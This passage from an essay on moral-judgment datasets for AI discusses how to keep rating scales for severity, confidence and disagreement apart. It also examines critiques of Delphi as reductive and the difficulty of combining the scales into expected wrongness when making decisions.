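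Perhaps people who had already called a tweet offensive felt that they had registered their objection. Similarly, a rater who has just called an act "extremely wrong" may feel silly admitting doubt on the next screen. Researchers can vary the order of the questions to measure this effect. They can also ask some raters only about severity, which would show whether the confidence question changes severity ratings too.

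A more basic problem is that "How sure are you?" could be about the verdict or its degree, as in Heinzelmann and Tran's pre-test, so two raters who think exactly the same thing might report very different confidence. Researchers could avoid this by asking "How sure are you that this was wrong?" and then "What is the lowest and the highest rating you would find reasonable?"

Answers to two questions can rise and fall together even when raters haven't confused the questions. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the severity of their 135 Reddit dilemmas, defining severity as the seriousness of what was at stake, regardless of who was at fault. An earlier version also included other ratings, such as whether the effects could be reversed. They dropped that version partly because the extra ratings mostly tracked severity. Serious harms may be harder to reverse, or a single overall impression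 may have driven all the ratings. The same two explanations could account for the correlation between extreme ratings and confidence.

Results are more informative when the same raters agree on one question but not on another. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas along with a description of the consequences. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the person described would benefit (kappa 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but much less on which action was preferable (kappa 0.32 to 0.36). The annotators evidently treated these as different questions, and their disagreement about the action probably didn't come from confusion about who would benefit. But these two questions differ much more than severity and confidence do, so they are easier to keep separate.

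### A test of separation

A direct test would change one thing about an item, or about the information given to raters, and check whether only the ratings on the matching scale change. The table gives invented examples based on a story about someone who takes cash from a drawer at work.

| Change | Should move | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The sum rises from £200 to £2,000 | severity | confidence that the person stole it |
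| The story no longer says whose money it was | confidence that it was theft | how bad it would be if it was theft |
| Raters see a poll in which opinion is divided | perceived consensus | severity |

If severity ratings fall when the story no longer says whose money it was, raters are probably using the severity scale to express doubt. This inference holds only if the severity question is conditional, because a rater asked simply "How wrong was this?" has good reason to give a lower answer when the act may not have been theft.

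Some effects of one scale on another are real and shouldn't count as failures. The Reddit experiment showed that a poll can make people less sure of their own verdict, so a drop in confidence after the poll wouldn't mean the confidence scale is faulty. The test should include only quantities that raters have no good reason to revise in response to the change.

The first row also needs care, because if the story makes the theft obvious, nearly everyone will choose the highest confidence for both sums, leaving no room for the ratings to rise. One solution is to leave the same moderate doubt in both versions. For example, the only evidence could be a witness who identifies people correctly 80% of the time. Raters should then be about equally sure that the person took the money whether the sum is £200 or £2,000. If they become surer as the sum rises, severity is affecting their confidence ratings.

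Separate groups should read the two versions, so that nobody can guess the purpose. Giving both groups the same reference act, as in magnitude estimation, would help them use the severity scale in the same way.

Showing that ratings did not shift takes more people than detecting a shift. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a researcher needs about 63 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. A non-significant result with so few people is weak evidence that nothing changed. If there is really no shift, the researcher needs about 430 people per version for the same chance of ruling out any shift larger than 0.2 points.

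None of the datasets in this section include such a test. Their items differ in many ways at once, so when two scales move together, it is hard to say why. The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to the third row of the table. But participants never rated severity themselves, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the votes would have changed their severity ratings.

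## Do separate scales answer the objection that moral scores are reductive?

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) uses Delphi as a case study to argue that nobody should train models to produce moral judgments. Ziems and colleagues, whose own dataset has separate scales for severity and agreement, say the critics found Delphi's approach "overly reductive and misleading".

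The reductiveness objection contains at least three claims:

- A single number loses information.
- Numbers of any kind leave out reasons, context and conflicting values.
- Averaging raters gives a crowd's opinion an authority it lacks.

Separate scales address the loss of information fairly well, but they do much less about missing reasons and unearned authority, which Talat and colleagues mostly write about.

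### Does a single number lose information?

Ten raters who all choose 3 may agree on how severe a wrong is, or they may all be unsure, and a single number can lose that distinction. Severity and confidence are different kinds of quantity, which is a philosophical reason to think that no single scale, however well designed, could measure both.

Smith (2004) makes the argument in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, an essay first published in 2002. According to the summary in Lenman (2003), *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, a value judgment can vary in three ways. Certitude is how confident the person is. Importance is how good or bad they take the thing to be. Robustness is how stable their confidence is when they learn something new.

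Importance is close to severity, but it also covers good things. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, give examples in which certitude and importance differ. Someone may doubt that living autonomously has great value in itself but be quite sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value.

Robustness is also distinct from confidence. MacAskill and colleagues describe a person who always has strong moral opinions, but whose opinions depend on which newspaper she has just read. They also describe someone who thinks it unlikely that insects have rights, and who finds it equally unlikely after reading more about it. That person's confidence is unchanged but more robust. The usual rating scales don't record robustness. To measure it, researchers would have to give raters new arguments and ask again.

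Smith uses the distinction against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are desires, or something like them, rather than beliefs. Desires vary in strength and in how long they last. If a desire's strength represents importance, nothing seems to be left to represent certitude.

The non-cognitivists who reply to Smith still distinguish certitude from importance, though someone could defend the single number by arguing that if moral judgments are just desires, perhaps each has only one strength to report. Lenman suggests that my certitude is my confidence that a cleverer, better-informed version of me would want me to do something, while importance is how strongly that version would want it. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, argues that confidence in a moral claim is the same thing as confidence in any other claim, and shows up in what a person would risk on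 the claim being true.

Ridge used to hold that certitude depends on how strong a person's moral motivation is relative to their other desires, but gave this up partly because of an example from Bykvist and Olson. When people fall in love, they gain strong new desires, so their moral motivation becomes relatively weaker. Ridge's old theory implies that they would become less sure of all their moral judgments, which is absurd.

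Confidence cannot exceed complete certainty, but severity seems to have no maximum, since we can nearly always imagine a worse act. Similarly, MacAskill and colleagues point out that desires have no obvious maximum strength.

The case for a single number is more practical. Every summary leaves out information, but that matters only if somebody needs it. A researcher who wants to know which of two very different acts people find worse may not need confidence ratings. People also tend to be more confident in extreme ratings, so a severity rating partly predicts confidence, though far from perfectly.

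Smith's distinction doesn't cover disagreement. One person can find an act grave and be unsure about it, but disagreement is a relation between several people's judgments, so no one person's rating could contain it.

Separate scales therefore do answer the complaint about lost information, to the extent that raters really keep them apart.

### What do numbers leave out?

Talat and colleagues object that Delphi judged acts without context. It received fragments such as "stealing money if you are bored", with no particular person, place or history. They cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read a text. They also doubt that anyone can always tell in advance which parts of the context will matter, so a standard list of background questions wouldn't fully solve the problem.

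It can also be unclear what kind of judgment a verdict is. Delphi returned "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. It returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee if you are Mormon and for drinking coffee if you are pregnant. These answers seem to concern health and religious rules more than morality. A reader would learn even less about the allergy from a severity of 2 and a confidence of 90% than from the words.

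In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Delphi's developers reply to some of this. They deliberately included a wide range of social judgments because moral psychologists have recently argued that no coherent line separates moral from conventional norms. They also show that Delphi can use context if the text supplies it. Delphi judged killing a bear "wrong", killing one to save a child "okay", and killing one to please a child "wrong". In a test with 259 situations, added details always moved Delphi's judgment in the same direction as people's. Agreement was 74.5% when the size of the change was also counted.

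So a score can respond to context, but it still doesn't give the reason for the verdict. Someone who thinks Delphi is wrong about the bear can't tell whether the bear's life, the child's upbringing or the law against hunting made the difference, and so has no stated reason to dispute.

Some developers get around this by keeping words next to the numbers. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, a chatbot is asked whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, and replies that it does so to relax and that it helps with anxiety. Four rules apply to the reply:

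- It is bad to use harmful substances.
- It's okay to try recreational drugs.
- Breaking the law is wrong.
- You should be able to use any medical treatment that works.

The reply breaks two of the rules and fits the other two. Ziems and colleagues cite each rule's severity and consensus ratings when they explain how they deal with the subjectivity of morality.

The ratings help, but the sentences preserve the reasons. A reader with only the eight numbers couldn't tell that one rule was about health and another about the law. The numbers also don't show how the rules weigh against one another for a person with severe anxiety.

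Jiang and colleagues go further in an experimental version of Delphi. For "shooting a bear to save your child", the system labels "shooting a bear" negative and "save your child" positive, and adds judgments based on general rules such as "do not kill". It then links the conflicting judgments in a graph. A program normally reduces the graph to one verdict, here "neutral", but Jiang and colleagues note that the graph itself can be the output when nobody needs a single judgment. This version was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on hard queries from the public demo and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones.

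The graph seems to me the best reply so far, because it shows what conflicts with what. But each judgment in it is only positive, negative or neutral. A severity score would show how much is at stake on each side, so the graph and the scales would be more useful together than alone.

Tests of models have the same gap. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, which may be a poor test of moral reasoning. A model could match people's severity, confidence and disagreement scores perfectly, but for bad reasons.

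### Does averaging give a crowd authority?

Talat and colleagues call this problem "the tyranny of the mean". They compare it to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the real weight. They consider it a category error to expect averaging to work for morality, which, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that anyone can check. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their paper, says that the average of moral judgments "is not inherently correct".

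Their main example is discrimination against Roma people, which majorities support in some parts of Europe. Suppose 95% of raters in a town are certain there is nothing wrong with refusing to rent a flat to a Roma family. Average severity will be close to zero, confidence high and disagreement low. All three numbers describe the raters accurately, but none indicates that the raters are wrong.

The argument holds even if there are moral truths. Averages are accurate when people's errors cancel out. If everyone at the fair had looked at the ox through the same distorting window, the average guess would have been wrong too. A shared prejudice skews average moral ratings in the same way.

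Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts people's judgments and doesn't prescribe a moral truth. They don't endorse every judgment in the training data they published, acknowledge that the raters were mainly educated white Americans, and say that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments but later held that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice sometimes overruling common opinion.

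In one of their own tests, for example, they combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to get 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and treated every disagreement from Delphi as a sign of bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said people *should* have the right, so some of the disagreements may have reflected how the world is rather than how people think it should be.

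The standard in this test was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. If the crowd had denied that homeless people have rights, Jiang and colleagues would have counted that view as a bias too. They evidently agree with their critics that the average rater can be wrong.

They still disagree about whether a model like Delphi can be purely descriptive. Talat and colleagues accept that moral ratings might be useful for describing a population's views, if the method holds up against surveys and other established methods. But they argue that a model that generates moral judgments is prescriptive, whatever its developers intended.

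I think the critics are right about Delphi's wording. "It's wrong" presents crowdworkers' judgments as a claim about the act itself. Developers could remove much of this false authority by writing "80% of the American crowdworkers we asked called this wrong" instead, whether they use one scale or three.

Better wording wouldn't fully satisfy Talat and colleagues, who believe that moral views develop through debate and that people must be able to contest a judgment and hold someone responsible for it. They use the phrase "populism without democracy" because a trained model reuses the crowdworkers' opinions in cases those workers never saw, and it isn't clear who should answer for the result.

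### The relocation argument

Even if a dataset has well-separated scales, a critic can still object that each scale is reductive, because it merges several things.

A severity score combines harm, intention, rights and other considerations into one number. In this invented example, a rater gives three very different acts the same severity score out of 100.

| Act | Main reason it is wrong | Severity |
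|---|---|---|
| A driver glances at her phone and breaks a cyclist's arm | harm | 60 |
| A man tries to push a rival down the stairs but misses | intention | 60 |
| A nurse secretly reads a neighbour's medical records | violated right | 60 |

Lenman finds a similar mixture in importance. Someone might think it very important to have a moderate desire for bodily pleasure, because a person without one would be missing something human. They might also think that bodily pleasure itself isn't worth wanting very much. These are both judgments of importance, and one number can't express both when they differ.

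Confidence combines doubt about facts with doubt about values. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a utilitarian who thinks a vegetarian diet is right. This person's confidence depends on how sure they are that the diet tends to maximise overall happiness and that overall happiness is what matters. Suppose the diet is right only if both claims are true, and the two doubts are independent.

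| | Sure of the facts | Sure of the values | Confidence that the diet is right | Confidence if a study confirms the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 90% | 70% | 63% | 70% |
| Person 2 | 70% | 90% | 63% | 90% |

Both would give the same confidence rating today, but the same study would affect them very differently.

Confidence ratings may also pick up ambivalence, which Ridge argues is not always uncertainty. We may hesitate to call a man with thinning hair bald, but we don't think there is a hidden fact to discover about whether he is. People who agonise over whether to tell someone about a spouse's affair, however, do seem to think there is an answer to find. People in either situation might choose the middle of a confidence scale.

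Disagreement, too, can come from ambiguous items, mixed feelings, inconsistent raters or real differences in values.

Adding more scales doesn't obviously answer the objection that moral scores are reductive, because each new scale can still merge different things. A scale for harm would merge pain, fear and financial loss, and a scale for pain would merge how bad it was with how long it lasted.

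### When is a partial measure good enough?

The natural reply is that a measure can be partial without being misleading. A thermometer doesn't measure the wind, but it still gives the right temperature. Moral words also merge different things, as when "cruel" describes the suffering someone caused, their attitude to it, or both. If merging were enough to make a measure bad, we would have to give up most moral vocabulary along with moral scores.

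I think this reply works when people would treat items with the same score in the same way even if they knew why each item got that score. A complaints office that uses severity only to decide which cases to read first could reasonably give the driver, the man on the stairs and the nurse the same priority. A court couldn't use the same 60 to sentence them, because it needs to know whether they meant any harm, and the score leaves that out.

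The reply can also fail when someone compares groups. Suppose two schools each report incidents with an average severity of 40. If one school has mostly accidents and the other has mostly deliberate bullying, the equal averages hide what a parent would most want to know. If the schools have a similar mix of accidents and bullying, the merging hides much less.

Researchers can split a scale when knowing the parts would change what someone does, and stop when it wouldn't. Each extra question takes up raters' time and may affect their other answers. But the people who collect ratings often don't know how others will use them, as with the psychologists who collected the Socio-Moral Image Database.

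This reply defends partial measures only against the charge of merging. It doesn't supply missing reasons, and it doesn't make the raters right.

### Decisions merge the scales again

Someone who has to act can't keep severity and confidence apart indefinitely. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, however many scores it has. One simple way to combine the two scores is to calculate expected wrongness:

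expected wrongness = chance that the act is wrong × severity if it is wrong

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that boiling a lobster alive is wrong, but that its severity would be 90 if it were. The same person is 90% sure that breaking a trivial promise is wrong, and would give it a severity of 10 if it were. Both acts have an expected wrongness of 9.

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends a more general version of this idea. It argues that a person who is unsure which moral view is right should choose the option with the highest expected moral value, averaged over the views. The argument covers only views that measure moral value on an interval scale, where equal steps mean equal differences, and only when values can be compared between views.

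These conditions also matter for severity scores. The table shows what happens to the tie between the lobster and the promise if the severity numbers change but keep their order.

| Severity scores | Lobster (10% chance) | Promise (90% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 and 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 8,100 and 100 (both squared) | 810 | 90 |
| 100 and 20 (10 added to both) | 10 | 18 |

If a scale shows only which acts are worse than others, all four rows represent it equally well, and the result of multiplication depends on which row is used. Labels from "not wrong" to "extremely wrong" usually establish little more than an order.

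The last row has a different problem. Adding 10 to every score moves "not wrong" from 0 to 10, but the formula still treats it as 0. If we include the chance that the act is not wrong, both acts come to 19 and the tie returns:

- lobster: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19
- promise: 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19

The short formula therefore works only if "not wrong" is 0 on the scale and both severities are in the same unit. The second condition is doubtful if the severities come from different raters or moral theories.

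### Why some people reject multiplication

Some critics doubt that moral theories share a unit. One theory may only rank options, and another may forbid certain acts without saying how bad each one is. It's hard to see what number would show how a broken prohibition in one theory compares with lost happiness in another.

Another worry is that huge severities could determine every decision. If an act has a 0.1% chance of being wrong with a severity of 1,000,000, its expected wrongness is 1,000, ten times that of an act that is certainly wrong with a severity of 100. A person who followed the formula might spend their life avoiding things that are almost certainly harmless. A scale from 0 to 100 prevents this, because a 0.1% chance can then add at most 0.1. But it also means that no act can score above 100, however terrible it is.

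A rival approach is to act on whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true. Someone who followed it would ignore the 10% chance about the lobster and keep the trivial promise. This avoids comparing severities between theories, but it means ignoring even a 49% chance of doing something monstrous.

Some trade-off between confidence and importance seems like common sense. According to Lenman, Smith observes that great confidence about something minor sometimes outweighs faint confidence about something major, and sometimes the reverse. Multiplying confidence by importance allows for both, but so do many other rules.

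### The advantage of merging at the point of decision

Even if the scales have to be merged, raters shouldn't just report a 9 for both acts, mainly because the best response to each act may be different.

Suppose that either act would have a benefit of 8, measured in the same units as severity. Each has an expected wrongness of 9, so by the formula a person should do neither. Now suppose the person could first find out for certain whether the act is wrong, and go ahead only if it isn't. For the lobster, there is a 90% chance of getting the benefit of 8, so finding out is worth 7.2. For the promise, there is only a 10% chance, so finding out is worth 0.8. It is therefore worth making nine times as much effort to settle the question about the lobster, a difference that two scores of 9 would hide.

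Keeping the scores separate until the decision also lets people disagree about how to combine them. Someone who rejects multiplication can apply another rule to the same ratings. Someone affected by the decision can say the severity rating was too high, or the probability too low, instead of disputing a single number. This gives them part of what Talat and colleagues ask for, provided the organisation publishes its rule and takes responsibility for it.

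The probability still needs a source, and it would be a mistake to use a vote share without further argument. If 10% of raters call an act wrong, it doesn't follow that there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. In the town where 95% of people see nothing wrong with turning away a Roma family, a developer who treated the vote share as a probability would enter a 5% chance of wrongness and so build the town's prejudice into the calculation.
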